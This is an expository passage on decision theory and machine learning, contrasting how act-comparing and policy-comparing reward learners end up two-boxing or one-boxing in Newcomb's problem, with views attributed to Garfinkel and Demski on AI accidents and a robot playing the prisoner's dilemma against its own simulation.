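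Garfinkel thought there was a less than 10% chance that research into the correct decision theory would help prevent large-scale AI accidents. Causal and evidential decision theorists already agree about how any given program will behave and what it will earn, and a designer who wants to avoid disasters needs to know those things. He was more hopeful about studying how algorithms perform, though still not very optimistic.

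### What training rewards

Engineers often train a system with rewards instead of writing its decision rule. The training method can determine whether the system learns to take one box in Newcomb's game. For example, a learner might play the game thousands of times, taking both boxes with probability *s* and adjusting *s* as it goes. The predictor knows *s* but cannot foresee the individual random choices, and it fills the opaque box with probability 1 − *s*.

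One kind of learner compares the recent average payoffs of the two acts and shifts towards the better one. The box is full equally often whichever act the learner happens to choose, so taking both boxes always earns $1,000 more on average. As the learner keeps raising *s*, the predictor fills the box less often, and the learner ends up taking both boxes for about $1,000 a game. It makes the same mistake as the agent in the previous decade's example that experimented, ended up with a $10 bill and missed a larger reward.

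Another kind of learner keeps *s* fixed for a long stretch, records its average earnings, and then tries a different value. Its average is

(1 − s) × $1,000,000 + s × $1,000

which is highest when *s* is 0. This learner ends up taking one box and earning $1,000,000 a game. Nobody has given either learner a theory of rational choice. The first compares the payoffs of acts and the second compares the payoffs of policies.

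The same training rule would also lead the first learner to take one box if the predictor could foresee each random choice, perhaps because it had a copy of the random number generator. The opaque box would then be full whenever the learner took one box and empty whenever it took both, so the average payoffs would be $1,000,000 and $1,000.

Demski raised a related possibility in reply to MacAskill. A robot that repeatedly plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself will see the simulation match its every move. Demski suspected that the robot would more easily infer that it controls the simulation than that the two run on separate computers and do not affect each other. Ordinary methods of learning about causes were not designed for this case, and Demski warned that they would find useful connections only by accident. If mutual cooperation gives each player 2 points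 and mutual defection gives each 1, a robot that infers it has control will cooperate. On the causal decision theorist's account, it earns the extra point because it is wrong about what its acts cause.
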